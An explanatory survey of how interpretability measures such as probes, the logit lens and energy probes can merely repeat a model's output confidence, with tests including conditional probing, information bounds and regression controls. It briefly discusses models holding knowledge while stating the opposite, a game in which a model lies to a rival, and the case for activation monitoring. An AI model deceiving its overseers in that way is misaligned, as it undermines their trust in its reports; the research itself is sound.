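# Interpretability measures that re-measure a model's outputs, and how to test for it

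## What it means for an internal measure to repeat the output

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers use it to find out whether a language model holds information that its answers do not show, for instance whether it represents a fact while stating the opposite. They compute numbers from the model's internal activations and give them names such as "truth", "uncertainty" or "self-knowledge". Sometimes such a number adds little information to what the output already provides. A measure is an output proxy if it is described as internal but the model's outputs largely determine its values.

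An output proxy can still be useful because it may predict a model's mistakes quite well. But it cannot support the claim that looking inside the model revealed something new, and much of the case for monitoring activations depends on that claim.

### From hidden states to an answer

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Most current models are transformers, which process the text through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, the model holds a vector of activations called the hidden state. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the hidden state at any layer as the sum of the input token's vector and everything the layers so far have added to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

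After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit. In the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), the hidden state has 1,600 entries and there are 50,257 logits. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total.

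Suppose a model completing "The capital of France is" had only three tokens to choose from, with logits of 4 for Paris, 2 for Lyon and 1 for Rome. Softmax gives them probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Output confidence is any number that can be calculated from this distribution alone. The most common choice is the highest probability, here 0.844. Another is entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread. Here it is 0.76 bits, and it would be 0 if the model were certain and 1.58 if all three tokens were equally likely. The logit difference, or margin, is the logit of one answer minus the logit of its rival, so 2 for Paris against Lyon. It equals the difference between the natural logarithms of their probabilities, because softmax divides by the same total for both answers and that total cancels.

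A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a label from a model's hidden states, without changing the model. A linear probe, the usual kind, multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results. Researchers fit the weights on some examples and test them on others. Barez and colleagues stress that a successful probe shows only that the label can be decoded from the hidden states, not whether the model uses that information.

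Papers often report a probe's success as an AUROC. For a probe of correctness, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) defines the AUROC as the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means the probe ranks the answers backwards, which also requires information about correctness.

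The logit lens, which needs no training, applies a model's final matrix to the hidden states of earlier layers. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the result as the token the model would output if it had to produce one at that layer. In GPT-2, the early layers gave nonsense or shallow guesses, and the later ones moved towards the final distribution, often getting close to it long before the last layer. One exception was a passage that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma". The second "plasma" became the top guess only in the very last layers, though the model must have kept some trace of the word to copy it. In the post, nostalgebraist warned that the lens shows "some of what is going on, not all of it".

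At the last layer, a logit-lens reading is the model's output, so agreement between a late-layer reading and the model's answer is weak evidence of anything. The tuned lens, a later variant, adds a learned transformation for each layer, trained to minimise the gap between the lens's distribution and the model's final one. Barez and colleagues caution that this can obscure intermediate steps and produce readings that resemble the final output.

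### Three routes to an output proxy

A measure can come to repeat the output by definition, by label or by correlation.

An internal measure can repeat the output by definition, as in this invented example. A researcher defines an "inner conviction score" for yes-or-no questions without referring to probabilities. To compute it, she subtracts the "no" row of the unembedding matrix from the "yes" row and takes the dot product of the result with the last hidden state. If the hidden state is (2, 1), the "yes" row (1, 1) and the "no" row (0, 1), the score is 2. The model's logits are 3 for "yes" and 1 for "no", so the logit difference is also 2. The two numbers agree on every prompt because subtracting the rows before taking the dot product gives the same result as taking the two dot products and then subtracting.

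Published cases are harder to spot. *K-Way Energy Probes for Metacognition Reduce to Softmax* (Cacioli, 2026) gives an example of a measure whose formula contains the output. It examines a confidence measure for predictive coding networks, image classifiers in which every layer has an explicit prediction error. The measure fixes each candidate class in turn as the answer, lets the network settle, and compares the total errors, or energies. Every layer contributes to the total, so the measure appears to use much more information than softmax. The derivation shows that, under the standard training set-up, the gap between energies is approximately the margin between log-probabilities plus a remainder that nothing in training ties to correctness. In all six experimental conditions, the energy measure separated right answers from wrong ones less well than softmax did. The experiments used one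 small network and a single random seed, and the derivation does not cover networks with attention or skip connections, so it does not apply to transformers.

A probe can repeat the model's output because of how its training data was labelled. Suppose a researcher gives a model 200 arithmetic statements, half of them true, and asks it to reply "true" or "false". The model gets every one right. The researcher labels each hidden state with the truth of the statement, trains a probe on part of the set, finds that it classifies the rest perfectly, and calls it a truth probe. Labelling the states with the model's answers would have produced the same 200 labels, and therefore the same probe. Only statements that the model gets wrong can show whether the probe follows the truth or the model's answer. On 50 such statements, a probe that follows the truth would be right every time, while one that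 follows the model's answer would always be wrong.

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) calls complete agreement between candidate labels "perfect aliasing". The paper studies a game in which a model should report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe fitted on those conversations gets the same labels whichever of the two it is meant to detect. Adding more conversations with allies would not separate them.

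A measure can also repeat the output through correlation, when the measure and its target are both correlated with the model's confidence and therefore with each other. In this case, neither the formula nor the labels match the output. Suppose a researcher computes a "turbulence" score, the amount by which the hidden state changes between two middle layers, and finds that high turbulence is associated with wrong answers. The invented figures below cover 1,000 questions.

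| Questions | Wrong when turbulence is high | Wrong when turbulence is low |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 210 of 500 (42%) | 90 of 500 (18%) |
| 500 with low output confidence | 200 of 400 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| 500 with high output confidence | 10 of 100 (10%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |

Over the whole set of questions, turbulence appears to be a fair error detector, but among questions of similar confidence it has no value. Turbulence was high mostly where confidence was low, and low confidence was associated with errors. Real data are seldom this clear. *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) found that, across 13 language models, controlling for confidence and activation size removed a little over half of a probe's signal on average.

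### Why some overlap is expected

An internal measure will normally share some information with the output, and this alone should not disqualify it. The model computes its logits from the last hidden state in one multiplication, so that state already contains whatever distinguishes one output from another. Because each layer adds to a running sum, much of this information may be present several layers earlier. We would also expect any measure of uncertainty to bear some relation to output confidence.

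The hidden state also holds a lot of information that the answer leaves out. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues showed images to three vision-language models and asked for a one-word reply on whether each image contained a certain object. They then trained probes to recover facts about the image from the hidden states, the final logits and tuned-lens readings. Probes on the hidden states recovered nearly everything with close to perfect accuracy, including the colours and number of background objects that the question never mentioned, though the position of the target object was harder to recover. The top two logits, for "Yes" and "No", contained mainly information relevant to the reply, such as how much noise the researchers had added to the image. Probes that used more of the logits recovered more. For example, when the question was about a blue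 sphere, they recovered some information about the sphere's material and size.

The amount of overlap therefore depends on what counts as the output. The word "Yes" carries a single bit. Many commercial interfaces also expose the top 20 logits, and someone with the model's weights can read all of them. A probe may provide a lot of information beyond the text of an answer but almost none beyond the full set of logits, so a claim of "information beyond the output" is hard to assess without knowing which output was used for comparison.

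### Gain over the output, and the choice of name

An internal measure can overlap with the output to different degrees, so the useful quantity is how much it adds to what the output already predicts. The first step is to build an output baseline, which predicts the same label using only the model's text, probabilities or logits. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* notes that long solutions and low-confidence solutions are wrong more often, so a baseline for predicting whether an answer is correct might use the answer's length and the probability the model gave to its own words.

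Scoring the baseline and the hidden states separately and subtracting can mislead, because the two may catch different errors. Suppose each predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.80. The difference is zero, but a predictor that uses both might reach 0.88 if they catch different errors, and will stay near 0.80 if they catch the same ones. *Conditional probing* (2021) separates these cases by comparing two probes. One receives the baseline and a block of zeros in place of the hidden state, and the other receives the baseline and the real hidden state. Since both probes have the baseline, any improvement from the first to the second is new information. This improvement is the conditional gain of the hidden states. The paper measures it in units of information, but the same comparison can be made with AUROC.

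Other common checks do not show whether a probe merely repeats the model's output. In a control task, researchers assign labels at random and test whether the probe can learn them. This catches probes flexible enough to memorise their training set. A probe that only reads the model's answer passes this check, because the answer is present in the activations. Repeating the analysis on a network with random weights shows only whether the result depends on training.

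A score that predicts errors about as well as softmax is a usable confidence score, but that result doesn't justify calling it metacognition. Psychologists call the property that would justify that name discriminant validity. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) defines it as the requirement that a measure not capture constructs it was not meant to capture. For example, a depression questionnaire should not turn out to measure anxiety. A measure that fails this requirement can lead people into the jangle fallacy, a term from the 1920s for assuming that two measures capture different things because they have different names.

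Researchers often do not show that a new measure captures something different from what existing measures capture. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) reviewed 17 papers that measure social concepts such as bias or ideology from numerical representations of text. None fully established this difference, called discriminant validity; 11 did so in part and 6 did not. Those papers do not study the inner workings of language models, so the counts do not apply to interpretability research, though the same omission is plausibly common there. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes the problem in interpretability as a gap between the quantity that a paper's narrative implies and the quantity that its method recovers. For example, a correlation between a probe score and errors, measured without controlling for output confidence, shows much less than the claim "the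 model knows it is wrong" implies.

### The word "circular"

Researchers sometimes call a measure that repeats the output circular, but the term has a different established meaning in neuroscience. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) defines a circular analysis as one whose assumptions distort its results. The paper focuses mainly on "double dipping", which is using the same data to select what to analyse and then to analyse it.

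Kriegeskorte and colleagues demonstrated the effect with brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers first searched all the scans for points in one brain region that responded differently between any two conditions. They then divided the scans into a training half and a test half, and used the selected points to decode which judgement the person was making, with over 90% accuracy. The same procedure gave equivalent results on random numbers, because the selection step had already used the test half and had picked out points where chance patterns agreed across both halves. When they selected points from independent data instead, decoding of the judgement fell to chance, while decoding of the type of object fell to about 75% and remained significant. Of 134 brain-imaging papers that five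 leading journals published in 2008, 57 contained at least one analysis with this flaw, though the researchers did not conclude that the main claims of all 57 were wrong.

Testing on new data guards against double dipping, because a chance pattern does not recur, but it does not guard against output proxies. The "inner conviction score" would match the logit difference just as exactly on a million new prompts, and the turbulence score would keep predicting errors for as long as it tracked confidence. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, distinguishes circular analysis of noise, which yields findings that fail to replicate, from circular analysis of knowledge, which yields findings that replicate but are redundant because they explain the same aspect of the data under two descriptions. Rubinov illustrates redundancy with a deliberately silly measure called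 "cosmicity", the degree to which a system resembles the universe. A brain scores highly because it has billions of nested and interacting parts, but anyone who knows how neurons are arranged already knows that.

Rubinov recommends testing a proposed feature against a model that already includes what is known, rather than against the usual weak null hypothesis, which almost anything would beat. For a measure taken from a language model's hidden states, what is known includes the model's output. Most probe results come with a comparison to chance, which doesn't account for that output.

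## What algebra and information theory settle before any experiment

Researchers can rule out some claims about an internal measure before they train a probe. They can write out the measure's formula and check whether it contains the model's output. They can also trace which quantities the model computes from which others, because the result of a calculation cannot contain information that its inputs lack. Both checks rest on assumptions that experiments can test.

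### The algebra of an energy probe

Cacioli's K-way energy probe is a worked example of the first check. The network sorts small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. A forward pass computes three hidden layers and then ten logits from the image. A second set of weights predicts each layer from the one above it. The energy is the sum of the squared errors of these predictions plus the cross-entropy at the output, which is the negative log probability of the target class.

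To score an image, Cacioli goes through four steps for each class:

1. Fix the output layer at that class, as a vector with a 1 for the class and a 0 for the other nine.
2. Set the hidden layers to their values from the forward pass.
3. Let the hidden layers adjust for 13 steps in the direction that lowers the energy.
4. Record the total energy.

The class with the lowest energy is the probe's prediction, and the gap between the two lowest energies is its confidence. The derivation that links this gap to softmax needs five assumptions:

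- The energy consists of squared prediction errors plus cross-entropy at the output.
- The output layer stays fixed at the candidate class while the hidden layers settle.
- The hidden layers barely move from their forward-pass values.
- The top-down weights always give the same prediction for the same class.
- After training, the top-down prediction from the correct class lies much closer to the top hidden layer than the predictions from the other classes do.

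The cross-entropy term looks like the obvious link to softmax, but it drops out. With the output layer fixed at the candidate class, the term compares that class vector with itself, which gives 1.46 for every one of the ten classes. What distinguishes the classes is the error one layer down, the squared distance between the top hidden layer and the top-down prediction for class *k*. Cacioli treats half this distance as the negative log-likelihood of the image under class *k*, as if each class were a Gaussian cloud centred on its prediction. Bayes' rule, with all classes equally likely beforehand, turns this into minus the log-probability of class *k* given the image. The fifth assumption then serves to equate that probability with the network's softmax probability p_k. The energy becomes

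E_k ≈ −log p_k + R_k + C,

where R_k is a residual that varies by class and C is the same for all classes. Subtracting the lowest energy from the second lowest cancels C:

E₂ − E₁ ≈ (log p₁ − log p₂) + (R₂ − R₁).

The first bracket is the logit difference between the top two classes. Training does not tie the second bracket, the residual, to correctness. AUROC depends only on how a score ranks the images, so without the residual the probe would do exactly as well as the logit difference. A residual unrelated to correctness adds noise to the ranking, so Cacioli predicts that the probe will do somewhat worse than softmax.

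The step from distances to probabilities is the weak one, because the correct class can have the closest prediction without the distances matching log-probabilities. Cacioli concedes that a reviewer who suspected that the fifth assumption contains the conclusion "would be raising a fair point". The result is also not an upper bound, since a residual could happen to correlate with correctness even if training never tied the two together.

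A shorter calculation, which Cacioli does not give, avoids the doubtful step but proves less. Let *z* be the top hidden layer, and let c₁ and c₂ be the top-down predictions for the two best classes. If *z* stays fixed, subtracting one squared distance from the other cancels the *z*² terms and leaves the dot product of *z* with c₁ − c₂, plus a constant. A logit difference has the same form, with rows of the output weights in place of c₁ and c₂. If the lower layers also stay fixed, their errors are the same for every class and cancel. The energy gap is then a second logit difference, computed from the same hidden layer with different weights. This removes the probe's main attraction, which was that it seemed to draw on every layer, though it does not show that the two sets of weights agree.

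### Testing the derivation

Cacioli reports six experimental conditions and describes the probe as below softmax in all of them, but only four compare the two. One of the other two tested the assumption that the hidden layers barely move. Settling lowered the energy by 0.08%, and the average change per activation was between 0.00016 and 0.0021. The last condition compared softmax confidence after predictive coding training and after ordinary training, and neither was consistently ahead.

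The table gives the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers in the remaining four. Softmax confidence here is the highest probability minus the second highest.

| Network | Energy probe | Softmax | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard predictive coding, 25 passes through the data | 0.7661 | 0.8712 | −0.105 |
| Ordinary classifier, top-down weights added afterwards | 0.7674 | 0.7765 | −0.009 |
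| Predictive coding with random noise during training | 0.7531 | 0.8290 | −0.076 |
| The same, with weight updates averaged over ten settling steps | 0.7537 | 0.8310 | −0.077 |

The gap in the first row grew from 0.066 after ten training passes to 0.105 after 25. Adding noise while the network settled at test time made the probe worse, and at the highest noise level its AUROC fell to 0.509, close to chance. These results come from networks with about 2.1 million parameters or fewer, one random seed and 1,280 test images, and were reported without confidence intervals.

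*Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (Cacioli, 2026), a pre-registered follow-up, addressed the single-seed limitation by training ten networks in each of three ways. With cross-entropy at the output, the probe was below softmax in all ten networks, by 0.082 on average (95% interval 0.070 to 0.094). Replacing cross-entropy with squared error reduced the gap by 54%, to 0.037. The third group used bidirectional predictive coding, which has no cross-entropy term and also predicts upwards from each layer to the next. In all ten of these networks the probe was above softmax, by 0.008.

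Cacioli chose the bidirectional networks because their hidden layers should move much more while settling. The plan required at least ten times more movement, but the networks showed only 1.6 times more, so we can learn little about settling from the result. The result also may not show information beyond the output, because the probe was probably close to an output measure here too. Over 99% of the energy in these networks came from errors in the upward predictions, and one of those errors is the distance between the candidate class vector and the network's output. If the hidden layers stayed still, subtracting two such distances would leave the logit difference, up to a scale factor.

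The follow-up also attributes about 66% of the original gap to the scale of the logits. This figure comes from an analysis that Cacioli added after the registered ones. Networks trained with cross-entropy had logits about 15 times larger than those of the other networks. Dividing them by 15 lowered the AUROC of softmax from 0.841 to 0.789, while the probe stayed at 0.761, so the gap shrank from 0.080 to 0.027. Cacioli suggests that rescaled softmax may be the fairer baseline. For testing whether a probe adds anything to the output, however, the better baseline is the strongest score the output provides, which is the unscaled softmax.

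The rescaling helps test the derivation. The derivation is about the difference between two logits, but the experiments used the difference between two probabilities, which depends on all ten logits. For example, logits of (4, 2, 1) and (4, 2, 2) have the same top-two logit difference, but their probability differences are 0.73 and 0.68. As the logits shrink, the probability difference becomes proportional to the logit difference, so both rank images the same way. When Cacioli divided the logits by 30, the AUROC of softmax levelled off at about 0.784. That should be roughly the AUROC of the logit difference, and the energy probe is only a little below it, as the derivation predicts. Most of the original gap between softmax and the probe would then come from the other eight logits.

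### The data-processing inequality

Few internal measures have a formula simple enough to expand in this way. A trained probe, for example, has thousands of learned weights, and writing them out explains little. A more general argument, from information theory, relies only on the order of the model's computations.

Let Z be the correct label, R the last hidden state, S the logits of the candidate answers and Ẑ the answer with the highest logit. The conditional entropy H(Z|R) is the uncertainty about Z that remains, on average, for someone who knows R and makes the best possible use of it. The model computes S from R, and Ẑ from S. Each step can lose information about Z but cannot add any, so

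H(Z|R) ≤ H(Z|S) ≤ H(Z|Ẑ).

By the data-processing inequality, the candidate logits S can't hold more information about Z than the hidden state R they are computed from. The information that R holds and S lacks is H(Z|S) − H(Z|R). A common argument that a model has hidden knowledge is that a probe on R is right where the model's answer is wrong. This compares the hidden state with the final answer and leaves out the logits, which are computed between the two.

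*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives an example in which this matters. In it, Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the hidden state is Z, and the two candidate logits are S = (0, Z − 2).

| Correct label Z | Logits S | Model's answer | Probability of answer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, −2) | 0 | 0.12 |
| 1 | (0, −1) | 0 | 0.27 |

The model always answers 0, so it is wrong whenever Z is 1. A probe on the hidden state recovers Z on every one of those errors, but so do the logits, because the second logit is −2 for one label and −1 for the other. Knowing the answer leaves one bit of uncertainty about Z, while knowing either the logits or the hidden state leaves none. The information is lost only when the model's rule picks an answer from the logits, so the logit margin is a minimum baseline for any claim that a model knows more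 than it says.

### Comparing the hidden state with the logits

A probe on the hidden state shows that the logits lack something only if it does better than a probe on the logits. Ravulapalli and Chadha ran this comparison on Pythia-1.4B, an open language model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. Each prompt paired six entities with six one-word tasks from a set of 25, added distracting text, and then asked for one entity's task. They trained one probe on the last hidden state and another on the 25 candidate logits, and tested both on prompts with new wording. They scored the probes by log loss, which is minus the log of the probability assigned to the correct task, so lower is better.

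The table covers only the prompts that the model itself got wrong. A positive difference would favour the hidden state.

| Training step | Model errors | Log-loss difference | 95% interval | Accuracy from hidden state | Accuracy from logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 232 | −1.811 | −2.053 to −1.564 | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| 143,000 | 193 | −0.007 | −0.179 to 0.162 | 14.0% | 18.1% |

At the late checkpoint there was no detectable difference. On all 250 test prompts, including those the model got right, the difference was 0.096 in favour of the hidden state, with an interval from −0.051 to 0.238.

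The large negative value at the early checkpoint reflects how badly the decoder of the hidden state fitted, since the inequality rules out the logits holding more information than the hidden state. That decoder had 20 training examples per task and 2,048 inputs, compared with 25 inputs for the logit decoder. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) makes a similar point about R², the share of variance that a predictor explains. Adding activations to a fixed baseline cannot lower R² in the full population, so a measured drop only reflects the difficulty of fitting a larger readout on limited data.

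The late result is also weak evidence that the hidden state and the logits are equally informative. Guessing at random among the six tasks in the prompt would be right 16.7% of the time, so neither decoder had learned much, and the test could easily have missed a real difference. In a separate experiment on the same checkpoint, a probe at a selected layer recovered the correct task in 95.3% of the cases the model got wrong. That figure compares a probe with the model's answer, so it doesn't show how much a good decoder of the logits would recover.

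Ravulapalli and Chadha also tested six models on predicting the value of a variable in a Python program. When a model's prediction was wrong, a probe recovered the right value at 5.8 to 9.3 times the chance rate. The probe did no better than the model's own logits on any of the six, and the value it recovered was often the model's second choice.

### How much of the hidden state reaches the logits

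The last hidden state can hold information that is missing from 25 candidate logits, but normally none that is missing from the logits for the whole vocabulary. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) shows that the full set of next-token probabilities determines the last hidden state up to a linear transformation.

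The difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits. Each logit is a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, so each difference gives one linear equation in those entries. For the largest GPT-2, there are over 50,000 equations in 1,600 unknowns. If 1,600 of these equations are independent, they determine the hidden state completely. Some tokens have nearly redundant rows in the unembedding matrix, so Nazir and colleagues took 100 more tokens than the minimum and chose them at random.

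They used this compression to reconstruct hidden prompts from a model's outputs. Given a single generation step from Llama 2, a reconstruction model recovered 27.0% of prompts exactly from the compressed probabilities, while an earlier method recovered 26.6% from all the probabilities. The compression therefore seems to have lost nothing useful for reconstructing prompts.

Any linear probe on the last hidden state therefore has an exact equivalent on the full logits. When the independence condition holds, the last hidden state cannot contain information missing from the full output distribution, however well the probe performs. Earlier layers and other token positions, however, can hold information that never reaches the last hidden state. Two models can also produce identical outputs from different hidden states. By the end of Pythia-1.4B's training, Ravulapalli and Chadha's probe was 0.317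 more accurate at the best layer than at the last one. They caution that this does not show that information disappears, since the last layer may only hold it in a form that is harder to read.

Most studies use far fewer logits than the whole vocabulary. In their experiment with yes-or-no questions about images, Fedzechkina and colleagues measured how the choice of logits affects what a linear probe can recover. The table shows their results for one of the three vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-8B, on computer-generated scenes of three to ten objects. The first two results columns give accuracy, and the last gives the average error in counting the background objects.

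| What the probe receives | Colour of the target | Size of the target | Error in object count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 0.12 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Top 2 logits ("Yes" and "No") | 0.14 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| All variants of "yes" and "no", about 10 to 13 logits | 0.36 | 0.65 | 1.67 |
| About 30 to 40 logits | 0.84 | 0.73 | 1.51 |
| About 500 to 600 logits | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Hidden state at the best layer | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 |

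The hidden state appears to hold much information that the output lacks when the baseline is only the top two logits. With several hundred logits, the advantage disappears for colour, nearly disappears for size and remains for the number of background objects. The pattern was similar for photographs. When the question was about something else, a probe on Qwen's hidden states was 94% accurate at telling whether an image contained a person. The top two logits gave 50%, which is chance, and about 13 logits per layer of the model gave 92%.

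Fedzechkina and colleagues also simulated a commercial interface that reveals only the 20 highest logits for each query. They filled in the hidden logits with the lowest visible value. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the best colour accuracy from this restricted output was 0.48, well above chance but far below the 0.85 from the full logits.

### Usable information and conditional probing

The data-processing inequality assumes an observer with unlimited ability to decode. Under that assumption, the prompt contains at least as much information as any hidden state, because the model computes its hidden states from the prompt. Hidden states are still worth studying, because much of what a model does is turn information into a form that is easier to use.

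Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, adapt the theory to observers with limited abilities. They begin by choosing a family of predictors V, for example all linear classifiers. The V-entropy H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average log loss that any member of the family can reach when predicting Y from X. The usable information in X is the amount by which knowing X lowers this loss:

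I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible function, V-information is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family of functions, computation can create usable information. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an encrypted message determines the original, so both have the same mutual information with the message's topic. A reader who cannot break the code can use only the decrypted text.

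A probe can therefore do better than a readout of the output without having any extra information. In *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, a linear probe on the last layer of a model that generates human motion predicted the balance of the finished motion better than a balance score calculated from the model's own estimate at the same step. The paper notes that this may only mean that the layer holds the information in a form that suits a linear probe, whereas the estimate needs a nonlinear readout.

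*Conditional probing* extends usable information to the question of what a hidden state adds to a baseline. If B is the baseline and *h* the hidden state, the conditional usable information is

I_V(h → Y | B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B, h).

The two terms correspond to the method's two probes, one without the hidden state and one with it. With log loss as the score, the difference between the probes' scores estimates this quantity. The true value is never negative if the probe family includes probes that ignore the hidden state. To apply the method to output proxies, a researcher uses the model's output as B.

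The original study examined where two older language models, ELMo and RoBERTa, hold grammatical information. Its baseline was word embeddings, the vectors a model starts from before it considers context. Subtracting the baseline's score from each layer's score suggested that ELMo's first contextual layer held 0.20 bits about a word's part of speech beyond the embeddings, and the second 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent loss between the layers was information that the embeddings already supplied. In RoBERTa, part-of-speech information missing from the embeddings also persisted into deeper layers than subtraction had suggested. For sentiment and the names of people and places, both methods showed the same pattern across RoBERTa's layers.

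A positive conditional gain still does not prove that the hidden state holds information that the output lacks. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time when some output score is 0, and 60% of the time when it is either −1 or 1, with all three values equally common. A logistic probe on the score alone can only predict that accuracy rises, falls or stays flat as the score increases, so by symmetry its best prediction is the same for all three values. If the hidden state contains the square of the score, adding it to the probe separates 0 from the other two values and lowers the log loss, even though the score already determines its square.

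*Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) proves that this can happen, with an example in which the gain is about 0.0257 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits) and the true additional information is zero. Padding the output-only probe's input with zeros, as conditional probing does, gives both probes the same number of inputs but does not help the output-only probe fit a curve. In the terms of Xu and colleagues, the gain is usable information for that family of probes, but it would be a mistake to report it as information missing from the output.

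A more flexible probe on the output and a fuller description of the output both reduce this risk. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* tests four descriptions, from the top probability alone to the complete list of logits sorted by size. Even the complete sorted list doesn't record which answer each logit belongs to. If a model is usually wrong when it favours one particular answer, a probe on the hidden state could learn that and appear to add information, although a probe on the unsorted logits could learn it too.

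## Regression controls: removing output confidence from a probe's score

Conditional probing requires a researcher to train extra probes. A simpler check for a finished probe is to remove output confidence from its score statistically and measure how much of the score's correlation with the model's errors remains.

### Partial correlation, residuals and nested regression

Let *x* be a probe's score for a token and *y* the model's loss, meaning its log loss on the token that actually came next. Let *z* be the model's output uncertainty, here one minus its highest next-token probability. The partial correlation between *x* and *y*, controlling for *z*, is

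r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

Suppose the probe correlates with loss at 0.55 and with uncertainty at 0.70, and loss correlates with uncertainty at 0.60. If the probe and loss were related only through uncertainty, they would correlate at 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42. The actual correlation is 0.13 higher. Dividing 0.13 by √(0.51 × 0.64), which is 0.571, gives a partial correlation of about 0.23.

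Residualizing gives the same answer and makes the steps easier to see. The researcher fits a straight line that predicts the probe's score from uncertainty and keeps the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and predicted scores. She then does the same for loss, again predicting it from uncertainty. The correlation between the two sets of residuals is also 0.23.

Nested regression measures how much adding the probe improves a prediction. In the example, uncertainty alone explains 36% of the variance in loss, and uncertainty and the probe together explain 39.3%. The gain of 3.3 percentage points is about 5% (0.23²) of the 64% that uncertainty left unexplained. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an answer is correct, researchers use logistic regression and compare the models with and without the probe using a likelihood-ratio test. In a large sample this test will detect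 even a trivial improvement, so the size of the gain matters more than the p-value.

Loss is usually skewed, with many small values and a few huge ones. Rank-based versions of these controls handle this by replacing each value with its position in the sorted list before computing the correlations. Rescaling the confidence score also doesn't change the result, as long as the order of the values stays the same.

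Papers often report the share of a correlation that a control "absorbs". That share depends on whether it is calculated from the correlation or its square. In the example, the correlation falls by 59%, from 0.55 to 0.23, but its square falls by 83%.

### Carmichael's test of next-token probes

Carmichael (2026) applied this method to next-token prediction in a range of open models. The procedure has five steps:

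1. Run the model on Wikipedia text and record its loss at every token.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the loss from the highest next-token probability and the norm (the length) of the hidden-state vector.
3. Label each token by whether its loss is above or below the regression's prediction.
4. Train a linear probe to predict this label from the hidden state at one layer.
5. On other text, compute the rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss, controlling for the same two quantities.

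The label is meant to mark tokens on which the model did worse than its confidence suggested. The table shows how the correlation in three models changed with the choice of controls.

| Controls | GPT-2 124M | Qwen 2.5 7B | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.549 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| Norm only | 0.532 | 0.646 | 0.212 |
| Highest probability only | 0.283 | 0.236 | 0.092 |
| Highest probability and norm | 0.282 | 0.240 | 0.107 |
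| The same two, with a nonlinear fit | 0.289 | 0.259 | 0.120 |
| Highest probability, norm and entropy | 0.196 | 0.103 | 0.035 |

Of the two standard controls, the highest output probability accounts for most of the drop in the probe's score, and the norm has little effect. Adding entropy, which is computed from the same output, removes 31% of the remaining score in GPT-2 and more than half in Qwen. A paper that used only the two standard controls would report 0.240 for Qwen instead of 0.103.

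Carmichael also tried to divide the absorbed signal among four controls: highest probability, entropy, the token's frequency, and how typical the hidden state was of the training set. Together they accounted for about 67% of the raw signal. Their individual shares depended on the order in which they entered the calculation, ranging from −2% to 26% for highest probability and from 5% to 36% for entropy. Highest probability and entropy are strongly correlated, so the split between them isn't meaningful, although the total is.

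The two standard controls removed an average of 57.7% of the raw correlation across 13 models. A revised version of the paper reports an average of 60.3% across 14 models, which doesn't change the conclusion.

### A predictor trained on the last layer

A few summary numbers cannot capture everything in an output distribution, so Carmichael ran a stricter test that also controlled for the prediction of a small neural network trained on the last layer's hidden state. That hidden state and the full set of logits normally determine each other, so this controls for whatever the network can extract from the complete output.

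In GPT-2 124M, the probe at layer 8 of 12 had a partial correlation of 0.290 under the standard controls. Adding the output-layer predictor as a control reduced this by about two-thirds, to 0.099. In the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, it reduced the correlation from 0.290 to 0.174. Carmichael concludes that the output layers of larger models discard more information about the quality of the models' predictions.

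That conclusion assumes that the predictor learned all the output information in the probe's score. On Qwen 2.5 7B, widening the predictor's hidden layer from 64 to 512 units barely changed the remainder, from 0.129 to 0.130, so the network's size was not the limit there. In the largest GPT-2, however, a predictor scaled up with the model left 0.211, more than the 0.174 left by the smaller one. A wider network can represent everything a narrower one can, so it should absorb at least as much. The larger remainder suggests a problem with fitting, and some of it may be output information that the predictor failed to learn.

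### Checks for artefacts

Two of Carmichael's checks test whether the remaining correlation is an artefact of the probe. In the first, he shuffled the training labels so the probe had nothing real to learn. On GPT-2 124M, probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.014 on average, compared with 0.292 for the probe trained on the real labels. On Pythia 1.4B, where the real score was 0.106, ten shuffled runs averaged −0.002 and none scored above 0.051.

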